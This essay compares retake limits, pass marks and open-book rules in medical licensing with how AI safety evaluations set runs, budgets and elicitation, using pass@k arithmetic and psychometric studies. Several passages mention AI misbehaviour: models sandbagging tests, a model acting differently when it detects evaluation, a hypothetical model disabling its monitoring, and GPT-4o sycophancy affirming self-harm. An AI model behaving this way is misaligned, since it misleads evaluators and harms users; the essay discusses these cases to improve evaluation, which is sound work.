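# Retries, drafts and open books in professional licensing and in AI safety evaluations

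## What licensing exams and AI safety evaluations try to establish

A professional licence is a government agency's permission to practise an occupation, and most candidates must pass at least one exam to get it. In an AI safety evaluation, a model's developer or an outside group tests whether the model could cause serious harm. Designers of both kinds of test must decide how many tries a candidate gets, whether it may revise its answers, what it may look up, and how much supervised work must come first. Licensing bodies set these terms in published rules, while evaluators set them when they choose the number of runs (independent attempts at a task, each starting from scratch), the token budget (how much text the model may read and write before the evaluator stops the run) and the scaffold (the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop).

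A rule that makes sense for licensing doctors can be exactly wrong for evaluating models. Licensing boards are reassured when a candidate passes, but a pass is alarming when the test measures whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

### What a licence certifies

*Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) cites estimates that more than 1,100 occupations in the United States require a licence and account for about 30% of workers. A candidate usually needs an education, a period of supervised practice (real work under a qualified person who is responsible for it) and a pass in one or more exams. The licence certifies only that the holder has reached the minimum competence needed to protect the public. In *Evaluating Licensure Exams*, a talk for a California licensing board, Buckendahl (2023) likened such exams to a driving test. They mark the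 point at which someone may start to practise, but do not predict who will be good at it.

The state tests people who already hold a degree because laypeople cannot judge a surgeon's competence, and because schools vary in quality and have a financial interest in keeping students.

Any such exam will pass some candidates who fall below the required standard (false passes) and fail some who meet it (false fails). In health care, a false pass can lead to someone's death, while a false fail deprives a qualified person of a livelihood and the public of a practitioner. Margolis and colleagues point out that no board can tell which candidates it has misjudged. It knows only that scores contain some error, so some candidates near the passing mark have landed on the wrong side of it. Retakes (new sittings after a failure, normally with different questions) make false passes more frequent because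 each one gives an underqualified candidate another chance to pass by luck.

Whether an exam is good enough for its purpose is a question of validity: the degree to which evidence supports the use people make of a test result. Validity therefore belongs to a use. The driving test may justify a driving licence and still be a hopeless way to hire a racing driver. The measurement theorist Michael Kane broke the argument for a use into a chain of inferences, which Margolis and colleagues apply to licensing:

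- from a performance to a score (did the markers follow the rules?)
- from that score to the score the candidate would get on all the questions the exam might have contained
- from there to performance in real work
- from all of this to a decision, such as granting the licence

Exam bodies are good at supporting the early links in the argument from exam results to real work, but the last step is weak, and in licensing nobody can fully check it. Ideally, evidence would show that people who pass practise competently and people who fail do not, but people who fail never get to practise. Researchers can get closer with voluntary certificates, because doctors without them still see patients. In one study that Margolis and colleagues cite, heart attack patients of board-certified physicians had 19% lower mortality than patients of uncertified ones. This is a correlation, and certified doctors may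 differ in other ways, but it is stronger evidence than is available for most tests of AI models.

### What safety evaluations decide

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) divided safety tests into two categories that evaluators still use. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would cause serious harm, either through misuse or unprompted, such as breaking into computer systems or giving workable instructions for a bioweapon. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as intended when it could do otherwise, for example whether it resists being shut down. The paper's rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. To release such a model, a developer needs strong controls against misuse and strong evidence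 from alignment evaluations.

The results of AI safety evaluations inform decisions about whether to continue a training run, whether to release a model and with which guardrails, and how tightly to secure it. Many large developers have written such decisions down as conditional commitments. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer commits to adding security measures, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring if a model could meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the version of OpenAI's framework that the Report tabulates, a "High" rating requires safeguards, and a "Critical" rating halts development until the safeguards meet a higher standard.

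In 2025 several developers announced that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed one of these thresholds, and they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Licensing boards treat doubt in much the same way, refusing a license to candidates who have not shown competence. But a candidate can demonstrate an ability by using it, while a developer who wants to avoid the safeguards has to show that the model lacks one. A model's failure at a task may only mean that the evaluator did not try hard enough.

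The error to fear in a safety evaluation is false reassurance, which means concluding that a model lacks a dangerous ability or tendency that it has. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, treats this as the normal direction of error. The worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that a model can do, and current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. The agenda cites OpenAI's evaluations in April 2025, which missed that a version of GPT-4o had become so sycophantic that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

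The results of AI safety evaluations depend heavily on elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to draw out a model's full ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, observed that models that fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed with them. It also reports that the evaluation group METR found that better elicitation made a much larger difference on certain tasks than moving from one model version to another. Licensing boards have no comparable worry, because their candidates want to pass and make the effort themselves.

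### The arithmetic of repeated runs

The cheapest form of elicitation is to let the model try again. Evaluators often report the result as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. For a single task on which each run succeeds with probability p, one run fails with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

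If a model succeeds at a task on 5% of runs, at least one of 4 independent runs will succeed 18.5% of the time, and at least one of 20 will succeed 64% of the time. An evaluator who tries once will therefore usually conclude that the model cannot do the task, even though 20 tries would usually include a success.

It is tempting to take a model's average score on a set of tasks, put it into the formula as p, and read off what more runs would achieve. This doesn't work. Suppose that a model always succeeds on 5% of the tasks and never on the rest. Its average is 5% after one run and still 5% after a thousand, because the tasks it can do were done the first time and the others are out of its reach. Three models with the same average on a single run can look like this:

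| Success rate per run | 1 run | 4 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on every task | 5% | 18.5% | 64% |
| 10% on half the tasks, 0% on the other half | 5% | 17% | 44% |
| 100% on one task in twenty, 0% on the others | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The top row gives the highest possible figure, because the curve of pass@k against p flattens as p rises and any unevenness between tasks lowers the combined figure. An average over single runs therefore determines only a range for pass@20, here from 5% to 64%. To find where a model lies in that range, an evaluator has to repeat each task and report success task by task. The UK AI Security Institute has directly measured the gains from larger token budgets and repeated submissions.

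### Why the errors reverse

The formula also applies to people, as long as they learn nothing between sittings. If a candidate below the standard has a 20% chance of passing any one sitting of an exam, the chance of passing at least once in four sittings, the limit in US medical licensing, is 59%. Every extra attempt raises the rate of false passes, which gives a board good reason to limit attempts.

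In a safety evaluation, the candidate is a model and the exam may be a dangerous task, such as breaking into a well-defended network. If p is 5%, an evaluator who allows one run has a 95% chance of seeing no success and being falsely reassured. With 20 runs, the chance is 36%. A lucky success distorts the result of a licensing exam, but here it is a true finding, because it shows that the model can do the task some of the time, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. Extra attempts lower the risk of false reassurance, and a cap on attempts borrowed from medicine would raise it.

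Extra runs help assess danger only when luck alone could not produce a success. A working break-in shows that a model can break in, however many attempts failed first. But one correct answer to a four-option question in 20 runs is little evidence of knowledge, because blind guessing would produce at least one correct answer over 99% of the time.

In an alignment test, the evaluator must find the failures. A model that behaves well in 19 runs and switches off its monitoring in the twentieth has a serious problem, but a best-of-20 score would record a success. It would also record a success for a model that misbehaved 19 times. More runs still help, but the evaluator has to let p stand for the chance of misbehaviour and look for the worst run.

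### How a model differs from a human candidate

Someone who retakes an exam has normally studied in between, so the board cannot tell whether a pass on the third attempt came from luck or learning. A model learns nothing between runs if its weights (the numbers, set in training, that hold whatever it has learned) are fixed and it carries no memory from one run to the next. Twenty runs are then twenty independent attempts by the same candidate. Evaluators can also copy a model and test the copies side by side, and a run usually costs little compared with a day in an exam hall, although long runs with large token budgets can get expensive. Answers within a single run are not independent, because a resubmission (a further answer in the same run, comparable to a revised draft) can build on what went wrong before.

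Testers can run checks on a model that they could never run on a person. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recommends asking a model the same question in several wordings, because small changes in phrasing are known to change models' answers. Testers can also reorder the answer options and see the effect on an identical candidate, or train models on the test task first to even out differences in preparation.

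Other differences make the evaluator's job harder. The candidate is hard to define because the same weights can give quite different results with a better scaffold, so Casper and colleagues want evaluation reports to document the system version, the environment and the elicitation procedure. A model may also behave differently when the situation looks like a test. Human candidates always know they are sitting an exam, which does little harm because the board wants to see their best work. In an alignment evaluation, the same knowledge can make the results unreliable. Apollo Research found that Claude 4.6 remarked on being evaluated so often that its results could not count as reliable evidence of its alignment. Experiments have also shown models deliberately underperforming in tests, which evaluators call sandbagging and bar examiners rarely have to consider.

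### Do methods for testing humans suit models?

Psychometrics, the science of measuring minds with tests, has been at this for about a century, and some researchers want AI evaluators to take over its tools. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*, make the case for item response theory, which treats a candidate's ability as a hidden quantity θ and each question as having properties of its own:

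P(correct) = c + (1 − c) · σ(α(θ − β))

Here β is the question's difficulty, α is how sharply it separates stronger from weaker candidates, c is the chance of guessing right, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. On a four-option question with c = 25%, a candidate whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly 62.5% of the time. Once testers have estimated these properties, they can give each candidate the most informative questions for that candidate, as computer-adaptive exams for people do. In one study that Zhuang and colleagues cite, 50 questions chosen this way from nearly 1,000 produced almost the same ranking of models as the full set, with a rank correlation of 90%. Testers can also use the method to find faulty questions, because stronger models get them wrong more often than weaker ones.

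The argument for adaptive testing is that a candidate's ability stays constant during a short test in which they learn nothing, even if their answers vary. That fits a model with fixed weights better than a tired human. But adaptive testing saves effort by ranking models by general ability and skipping questions that look too hard. A safety evaluator wants to know whether a model can do one particular hard thing at least occasionally, so skipping the hardest tasks is risky.

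Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, object to treating a model's score on a human test as a measure of a human trait. They call this an "ontological error" and compare it to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, which may produce a reading even though the robot has no pulse. They argue that human and model scores are not comparable unless testers have checked for measurement invariance, which means that candidates with the same level of the underlying trait have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. They also warn of false certification, in which headlines about models passing the bar exam encourage misplaced trust, and point to three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had invented.

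The evidence for a failure of invariance is strong for personality tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews studies in which models agreed with both a statement and its opposite, and in which their answers lacked the five-factor structure found in people's answers to the same questionnaire. The evidence is less clear-cut for ability tests. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) fitted the standard human factor model to a large set of benchmark results and found that its dominant "ability" was largely a proxy for model size. Adding model size to the factor model gave capability estimates that better predicted scores on benchmarks outside the original set. That seems like a reason to keep the human method but adapt it.

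The two camps agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Sühr and colleagues want new, psychometrically rigorous tests for models, and Zhuang and colleagues concede that the field may need a separate "Machine Psychometrics". *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) had already taken a position between them, which is to use psychometric methods but not the existing human tests. That position seems right for safety evaluations. The criticism also applies less to them than to other evaluations, because an evaluator who watches a model break into a network doesn't need to attribute intelligence or any other human trait to it.

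As in licensing, the link between test scores and the real world is weak in AI evaluation. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, just over half offered any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds a similar problem in safety benchmarks, whose developers often assume that scores are connected to real harm without justifying it.

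*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) suggests assessing a claim that a model cannot do something by asking how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. For example, a model that cannot do a task fails every run, but a model with a 5% chance of success also fails a single run 95% of the time, so one failure hardly distinguishes them. Twenty failures in a row are about 2.8 times as likely from the first model as from the second, which is still rather weak evidence. The reviewers did not publish such numbers for the real safety case because the probabilities were too subjective and the main disputes were about whether the tasks tested the right ability and whether the results would carry over to deployment.

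## US medical licensing: four attempts per exam

State medical boards in the United States rely on a three-part exam, the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), when deciding whom to license. The Federation of State Medical Boards runs it with NBME, an organisation that develops medical exams. Step 1 has about 280 multiple-choice questions on the basic sciences, and Step 2 has about 316 on the clinical knowledge a doctor needs to treat patients under supervision. Step 3 takes two days, includes 13 or 14 simulated cases, and covers the knowledge needed to work unsupervised. Candidates usually have to answer about 60% of the questions correctly to pass.

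Under the rules in USMLE's *2027 Bulletin of Information* (2026), anyone who has attempted a Step four times without passing may not apply for any Step again. Incomplete attempts count, so a candidate who starts the exam and leaves early may use up one of the four. Candidates may not take the same Step more than three times in 12 months, and a fourth attempt must come at least a year after the first and at least six months after the third. They also may not take a Step just to see what it is like. The transcript lists a candidate's complete exam history, so a licensing board can see any failed attempts.

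These limits are fairly new. McManus and Ludka (2012), in *Resitting a high-stakes postgraduate medical examination on multiple occasions*, described the USMLE as having no limit of its own, although 41 state boards set one for at least part of the exam. The USMLE introduced a limit of six attempts per Step that year. Its rules for 2018 (USMLE, 2017) kept that limit and were also more lenient than the current rules in another way, because a candidate who used all six attempts at one Step could still take the others. The limit of four has applied to all applications since 1 July 2021. Some states set stricter limits, and many require candidates to pass every Step within a set period, such as seven years.

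### Why the limit fell from six to four

According to USMLE, the exam's governing committee wanted to protect the exam's integrity and bring its attempt limit closer to those most state boards already had. It had also seen data showing that people who attempt a Step more than four times rarely go on to finish the exams, get a postgraduate training place and obtain a licence. USMLE (2020) also mentioned exam security in its announcement.

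The small number of people who get a licence after many attempts is weaker support for a limit than it seems. If most states already turn candidates away after a few failures, few people with many attempts will get a licence, however much they have improved. And if hardly any get through, a limit cannot prevent many false passes, though it may spare some people years of preparing for an exam they are unlikely to pass. The security argument seems stronger, because candidates see a few hundred confidential questions at every sitting.

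Arnhart and colleagues (2021) looked for signs of harm in the disciplinary records of 219,018 physicians. The odds that a physician had been disciplined rose by 7% with each extra attempt at Step 1, 9% at Step 2 and 11% at Step 3. They cautioned that these effects are small. If boards disciplined 1 in 100 of the physicians who passed Step 3 on their first attempt, an 11% increase in the odds per extra attempt would raise the rate to 1.1 in 100 among those who needed two attempts and about 1.4 in 100 among those who needed four.

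D'Eon and Kleinheksel (2022), in *The Sky Should Be the Limit*, responded that attempt limits will not reduce disciplinary actions. The disciplinary data can't show whether they are right, because candidates stopped by a limit never get to practise. But such a weak correlation is a poor reason to choose a limit of four attempts over six.

### What retakes do to false passes and false fails

Researchers need a statistical model to count the errors that retakes cause and prevent. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, built one for 147 medical students at Heidelberg. To get credit for a group of subjects, the students had to pass written exams in internal medicine and clinical chemistry, plus a practical exam. They could retake each exam up to twice.

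The model defines competence independently of any one exam. For the written papers, a student meets the standard if they could correctly answer 60% of all the questions in the pool. Each paper contains only a sample of the pool, so a student's score is their true level plus some error. A student who could answer 58% of the pool will sometimes score 61%. The researchers estimated how the true levels were distributed from the spread of the scores and the reliability of each exam. They then simulated students with those true levels, drew a new error for every sitting, and counted who passed.

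In the model, 2.32% of students fall below the standard in at least one subject. For every 10,000 students, the results come out like this:

| | No retakes | Two retakes of each exam |
|---|---|---|
| Below the standard, but pass (false passes) | 40 | 124 |
| Below the standard and fail | 192 | 108 |
| Meet the standard, but fail (false fails) | 340 | 22 |
| Meet the standard and pass | 9,428 | 9,746 |

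With retakes, more than half of the students below the standard pass (124 out of 232, or 1.24% of all students). Möltner and colleagues reasonably conclude that the system is poorly suited to identifying these students. But retakes also reduce the total number of mistakes from 380 to 146, by preventing 318 false fails while adding 84 false passes. They therefore do more good than harm unless a false pass is at least about four times as bad as a false fail, which could be a reasonable view for an exam that lets people treat patients.

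Retakes also make failure more informative. Without them, only 36% of the students who fail are really below the standard, compared with 83% of those who fail the same exam three times. A pass becomes slightly less informative, because the share of passing students who are below the standard rises from 0.4% to 1.3%.

So many students below the standard pass because most of them are only just below it. When few students fail, those who do tend to score close to the pass mark, where small errors decide the outcome. The model implies that 60–65% of students who fail any one of the Heidelberg exams would pass an equivalent exam without learning anything more.

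The Heidelberg rules are also more generous than three attempts at the whole set would be, because students keep each exam they pass and retake only the others. Students below the standard have, on average, a 17% chance of passing all three exams on the first try, and 53% of them pass all three under these rules. If they had to retake all three exams each time, at most 43% would pass within three tries, by the pass@k formula. USMLE candidates also keep the Steps they have passed.

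Retakes can correct false fails but not false passes, because boards don't retest people who passed. A USMLE candidate who has passed a Step may not take it again, except to meet a time limit set by a licensing authority or another recognised body. *Why can't I re-take USMLE Step 1?* (2019), a blog post by the Sheriff of Sodium, suggests a sensible administrative reason for this. When someone fails and then passes, a medical board can explain the change by saying that the candidate has since become competent. If someone passed and then failed, the board would have no such explanation and no clear next step, since the candidate might fail a third exam too.

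Rescoring an exam doesn't help much with either error. Candidates can pay for a recheck of their score, but according to USMLE no recheck has ever changed one. The uncertainty comes from which questions were on the exam and how the candidate was doing that day, not from the scoring.

Möltner and colleagues propose using two exams. The first would be an ordinary exam with a pass mark so high that almost nobody below the standard could reach it by luck. Everyone else would take a second exam, with questions chosen to separate candidates just above the standard from those just below it. They admit that this would be hard to organise at a university. However, the second exam would provide better evidence than an ordinary retake, which only collects more of the same kind.

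The Heidelberg figures have three limitations. The model assumes that measurement error is equally large for every student. If it is larger near the pass mark, the real decisions are less accurate than the table indicates. The researchers also had to transform the scores to fit a normal distribution, which moved the weakest students closer to the pass mark and so overstates their chance of passing by luck. The most important assumption is that students learn nothing between sittings, but a student who fails, studies for three months and then passes may have reached the standard.

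### Luck or learning

McManus and Ludka had unusually good data for distinguishing the two. The MRCP(UK), the membership exam of Britain's Royal Colleges of Physicians, had had no limit on attempts since 1999. The records contained 70,856 attempts at Part 1, a multiple-choice exam, by 39,335 candidates, two of whom had taken it 26 times.

Luck can help one person pass, but it cannot raise the average mark of a large group. The average at each attempt is misleading, though, because stronger candidates pass and drop out of the data. McManus and Ludka therefore fitted a model that follows each candidate across attempts. They found that, compared with the first attempt, a typical candidate scored about 4 percentage points higher on the second, 7 points higher on the third and 9 points higher on the fourth. Later gains were smaller, but candidates were still improving between the ninth and tenth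 attempts. On Part 2, a more advanced written exam, they improved up to the fourth attempt, and on the clinical exam up to the sixth.

Regression to the mean does not fully explain this improvement. People who do unusually badly once tend to do better next time, whether or not they study. But the average first mark was about 4 points below the pass mark, so candidates who failed by less than that had done better than average. Regression alone should have lowered their marks on the second attempt, yet they improved too.

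Other research supports the same conclusion. McManus and Ludka cite a study of a clinical exam by Raymond and colleagues, in which candidates who failed had a different pattern of marks across the parts of the exam from those who passed. Those who passed on a second attempt had a pattern similar to that of people who had passed first time, which would be strange if they had merely been lucky.

So the Heidelberg model probably overstates how many people who pass a retake are below the standard. But some MRCP candidates may never reach the standard, because each candidate's marks seem to level off at a ceiling. The average ceiling is almost 10 points above the pass mark, but ceilings vary so much that about a fifth of candidates have one below it, if ceilings follow a normal distribution as the model assumes. Those candidates can pass only by luck, and every attempt gives them another chance.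 Candidates with low first marks also tend to have low ceilings, so the first result remains informative long after the candidate has improved on it.

Candidates' marks on their first attempt at Part 2 depended strongly on their first mark in Part 1, and only slightly on how fast they had improved before passing it. A doctor who passes Part 1 on the eighth attempt has met the same standard as one who passes on the first, but will usually do less well afterwards. This seems a good reason to put every attempt on the transcript, as the USMLE does.

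All these figures are about ability to pass exams. McManus and Ludka use "true ability" to mean the mark a candidate would get if the exam contained no error, and they warn readers not to confuse it with how good a doctor someone is.

### A higher pass mark instead of a limit

McManus and Ludka wrote while Britain's medical regulator, the General Medical Council, was considering a limit of six attempts. They thought that neither a fixed limit nor unlimited attempts could be justified. Luck starts to help candidates at the second attempt, and its effect doesn't change suddenly at the seventh. A limit of six would not prevent lucky passes on the second and third attempts, when most successful retakes happen. Of the 10,951 doctors in their data who had passed all three parts of the exam, only 2.8% had needed more than six attempts at any part. The limit would have stopped these doctors, some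 of whom had presumably reached the standard.

The USMLE's limit is also open to a legal complaint, because it counts a candidate's attempts regardless of what they have learned since. McManus and Ludka quote an American court that rejected a rule in Georgia on similar grounds. Under that rule, teachers who had failed an assessment six times could never be certified. The court called it "arbitrary and capricious" because no further education or experience could change that outcome.

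The proposed alternative is a pass mark that rises with each attempt. In a 1989 paper, the measurement researcher Jason Millman had already examined how to set pass marks when candidates have more than one attempt.

Take the standard error of measurement, the typical gap between a candidate's score and their true level, as the unit. One candidate is truly one unit below the standard and another is one unit above it. Neither learns anything between sittings, and the errors follow a normal distribution. These are their chances of passing at least once:

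| Candidate's true level | One attempt, ordinary pass mark | Four attempts, ordinary pass mark | Four attempts, pass mark 0.72 units higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit below the standard | 16% | 50% | 16% |
| One unit above the standard | 84% | 99.9% | 98% |

With four attempts at the usual passing mark, the weaker candidate has an even chance of passing. If the board raises the mark by 0.72 units on all four attempts, that candidate's chance falls back to what it was with one attempt at the usual mark, while the stronger candidate's chance remains much higher than it was with one. Retakes with a higher mark distinguish the two candidates better than a single exam does, because the board can use more evidence about each person.

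With the higher mark, the stronger candidate fails the first sitting 39% of the time, up from 16%, and has to retake the exam. A mark that starts at the ordinary level and rises for later attempts would avoid this, but it would let more weak candidates through at the first attempt.

Burr, Morrison and colleagues (2018), in *When another assessment attempt is bad for progress*, also argue for requiring higher marks on retakes. They cite data from two medical schools, analysed by Pell and colleagues, in which 5.9% of students failed an exam the first time and 6.6% of those students failed the retake. One would expect a much higher failure rate among students who had just failed. The retakes may have been easier. Candidates know what to expect the second time, teachers may drop hints, and some markers are lenient with people who have a lot at stake. Because so few people take retakes, examiners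 also have less data for spotting faulty questions. But the students might also have spent the summer studying, and the failure rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Burr and colleagues report that students who pass a retake often do better in the next stage of the course than students who passed first time, although not every study finds a significant difference. This counts against the view that retakes mostly let weak students through. Nearly failing may have frightened the retakers into working harder. Burr and colleagues would prefer to abolish high-stakes retakes and combine the results of many smaller tests.

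The main objection to a rising pass mark is that it would be unfair, because two people could get the same score on the same day but only one would become a doctor. McManus and Ludka reply that the earlier results are evidence too. They even suggest setting a separate pass mark for each candidate based on all their previous marks, so that someone who had failed badly would have to do better than someone who had narrowly missed. This is right for a candidate whose ability stays the same. But their own data show that candidates improve, and old marks understate the ability of someone who has improved a lot. A fair rule would have to estimate how much people usually learn between attempts and allow for it, which they concede would be far from straightforward, whereas a four-attempt limit is much easier to apply.

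Burr and colleagues describe a simpler rule that another researcher had proposed for students with borderline scores. If the retake score is more than one standard error above the pass mark, the student passes. If it is the same as before or lower, the student fails. Like a rising pass mark, this rule requires stronger evidence from someone who has already failed, but examiners could apply it without modelling each student's history.

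### Questions that candidates have seen before

Candidates can also improve their scores by learning the test without learning much about the subject. Burr and colleagues point out that when examiners reuse questions from a bank, candidates are more likely to see familiar questions each time they retake the exam. Reusing some questions lets examiners check whether this year's paper is harder than last year's. About 30% of the questions in a typical MRCP written paper had appeared before.

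McManus and Ludka describe Cha Sa-soon, a 68-year-old South Korean woman who passed the theory part of the driving test on her 950th attempt. The test had 40 questions and a pass mark of 60%. Assuming four options per question, blind guessing would succeed about once in 1.7 million attempts, so the chance of passing within 950 attempts would be less than 1 in 1,700. Her scores had also risen gradually, so she did not pass by luck alone. But driving tests often draw on a fixed and sometimes published pool of questions, and she could have memorized the answers, so the pass alone doesn't show that she had learned the rules of the road.

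The USMLE program tries to prevent this by giving candidates different versions of each exam with comparable content. Its rules forbid candidates to discuss the questions or reconstruct them from memory. The program can also cancel a passing result if it has good reason to doubt that the result reflects real knowledge.

Giving retakers the same questions may be less of a danger than it seems when an exam tests specialist knowledge. In an experiment published in 2009, Raymond, Neustel and Anderson randomly assigned 541 people who had failed a national certification exam to retake either the same version or a new one. Those who got the same version answered faster, but their scores rose no more than the others' did. Most had presumably never found out which of their answers were wrong. The result would not carry over to a test whose answers are public.

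### Retakers in the comparison group

Retakes also affected an early and famous comparison between AI and human professionals. In 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on the bar exam, which US lawyers must pass. Eric Martínez later found that the comparison group came from February sittings, when many candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July. These repeat takers score well below the usual average. Compared with first-time takers, GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile.

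Medicine had a similar episode in late 2022 and early 2023, when reports that ChatGPT could pass the USMLE caused a good deal of excitement. The reports were based on sample questions that anyone can download. In *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment*, Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues examined how far such results carry over to the real exam. Today's models are far stronger than those in either episode, but a percentile still depends on who else took the exam.

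## Internal medicine boards and the 2026 bar exam: which resources candidates may use

Besides limiting attempts, an exam body has to decide what candidates may look up. Candidates in a closed-book exam must rely on memory, while those in an open-book exam can consult references, so their results also depend on how well they find and apply information.

A closed-book exam tests what a doctor knows without help, which matters when a patient has stopped breathing and there is no time to search. Doctors also need this knowledge to recognize when to search, since a doctor who has never heard of a dangerous drug interaction won't look it up. An open-book exam can miss this gap because candidates know from each question that there is something to find. But a closed-book exam can't show whether a doctor can find a reliable source, read it quickly and apply it to a patient. It can also wrongly fail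 doctors who have forgotten details that any careful colleague would check.

### A randomised trial with 825 physicians

The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certifies specialists in adult medicine. Its certificate is separate from the state licence, and doctors must pass further assessments to keep it. Many complained that the closed-book exam did not reflect their work, in which they look things up every day.

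In *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics*, Lipner, Brossman and colleagues (2017) tested how access to a reference would affect the exam. They randomly assigned 825 physicians to four groups, which all answered the same 120 questions in two modules of 60. Two groups worked from memory, and two could use UpToDate, an online reference that summarises medical evidence. One group of each kind had the usual two hours per module, and the other had two hours and 15 minutes.

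The physicians averaged 79 seconds per question without access to UpToDate and 110 seconds with it. They opened it for 45% of the questions, according to *‘Open-book’ format does not appear to affect MOC test performance* (2017), a news report for internists in I.M. Matters. If the lookups account for all of the extra time, each took a little over a minute on average.

The exam separated strong from weak candidates slightly better with the reference. Average discrimination, the α in the item response formula, rose from 0.34 to 0.39. Ignoring guessing, a question's information about a candidate whose ability is close to its difficulty is proportional to α². An open-book question therefore gave about 1.3 times as much information as a closed-book one ((0.39/0.34)² ≈ 1.32), but it also took 39% longer. Per hour of testing, the two formats were about equally precise, so ABIM could make the exam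 more realistic with almost no loss of precision.

One possible reason a reference makes an exam more discriminating is that stronger physicians gain more from it than weaker ones, as the medical journalist Kuehn (2017) reported. A doctor who already suspects the right disease can confirm it in a minute, while one with no idea doesn't know what to search for. *Evolving Assessment in Medical Education*, a review, suggests that examiners may also write harder questions for open-book exams, but doesn't settle whether they do. Harder questions can't explain the result of the ABIM trial, in which everyone got the same questions.

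Lipner and colleagues also found that a single underlying ability explained most of the differences in candidates' answers, whether or not they could use the reference. This is evidence against the worry that an open-book exam mainly tests skill at searching.

### Do references raise scores?

*Effects and Unforeseen Consequences of Accessing References on a Maintenance of Certification* examined the results of 546 physicians who took a subspecialty recertification exam between 2013 and 2016. Physicians with references scored substantially higher, averaging 534 points against 473 for those without, after adjustment for scores on their first certification exam. ABIM (2017), by contrast, expected that the open-book format would hardly change the pass rate. The study was not a randomised trial, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. But its physicians had their certificates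 at stake, unlike the volunteers in the ABIM trial.

If references raise scores this much and a board keeps its old pass mark, some candidates will pass who would have failed before. Whether these are false passes depends on whether the standard is meant to cover what doctors know or what they can do with a reference at hand. The board has to decide that before it can set a sensible pass mark.

Time limits also matter more when candidates can use references. In the subspecialty exam, physicians with references were 13 times as likely to finish a section with less than a minute to spare. In the ABIM trial, only 54% of those who answered a survey said they had enough time to look things up. More time would make the exam more comfortable but would also let candidates rely more on searching and less on their own knowledge. Lipner and colleagues' favourable conclusion applies only to exams with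 a time limit.

The trial tested one reference, on doctors whom ABIM had already certified, so it shows little about people seeking a first licence. It also had conflicts of interest, because ABIM employed three of the four researchers and the company behind UpToDate was a possible supplier for the real exam. In an editorial that Kuehn describes, Steven Weinberger of the American College of Physicians objected that distinguishing stronger doctors from weaker ones was the wrong priority. He thought that recertification should find the gaps in a doctor's knowledge, help the doctor close them, and check that they have closed.

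### From one reference to almost anything

In 2018 ABIM added UpToDate to its recertification exams. Lipner (2018), in *Physician Driven Change*, reported that more than 4,000 physicians had taken the new version that spring. Some complained that it loaded slowly, and one asked for other references as well.

ABIM went much further in 2022 with its Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment, which doctors can take at home instead of sitting an exam every ten years. Participants get 30 multiple-choice questions each quarter, or 600 over five years, and may use any resource they would use in practice except another person. According to ABIM's *FAQs*, they have five minutes per question, plus a bank of 30 extra minutes a year. They immediately see the correct answer and the reasoning behind it, which provides some of what Weinberger wanted. ABIM decides whether participants pass after five years and will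 announce the first decisions in February 2027. Doctors who fail have a year to pass the traditional exam.

Participants must open at least 500 of the questions. Every question they open counts, so they can't look through the questions and answer only the easy ones. But they can stop after 500, so a doctor whose score is just above the pass mark by then can keep it without risking it on another hundred questions. This gives borderline candidates a small extra chance of a false pass.

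The 2017 trial is only partial evidence for this format, because its participants had one reference and about two minutes per question. The difference in time may be smaller in practice. ABIM's *Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment*, a web page from early 2025, reported an average of less than two minutes per question, close to the open-book average in the trial. That average doesn't show how many doctors use the full five minutes when they are stuck.

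### The rule on AI tools

ABIM's code of conduct allows printed and electronic resources but forbids participants to copy or transmit the questions. McDonald (2026), ABIM's president, wrote in *Protecting the Validity of Assessment* that pasting the full text of a question into an AI tool breaks the rules. ABIM had temporarily suspended a small number of doctors for breaking its rules on sharing questions and had excluded an even smaller number, who now have to take a proctored exam.

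In May 2026 McDonald clarified that participants may use any resource they would consult in practice, except another person (ABIM, *Internal Medicine Board Meeting Summary Spring 2026*). A doctor may therefore ask an AI tool how to treat a disease, but may not give it the complete question and answer options.

ABIM justifies the rule mainly by copyright and the need to keep questions secret. The rule also helps the score reflect medical knowledge, because working out what to ask takes some knowledge and pasting in the whole question may take none. But it is hard to say exactly what the rule forbids, since a doctor can describe a case in a few words of their own, and the rule is hard to enforce in people's homes. ABIM looks for suspicious patterns in the answers and otherwise relies on the honesty of nearly 90,000 participants.

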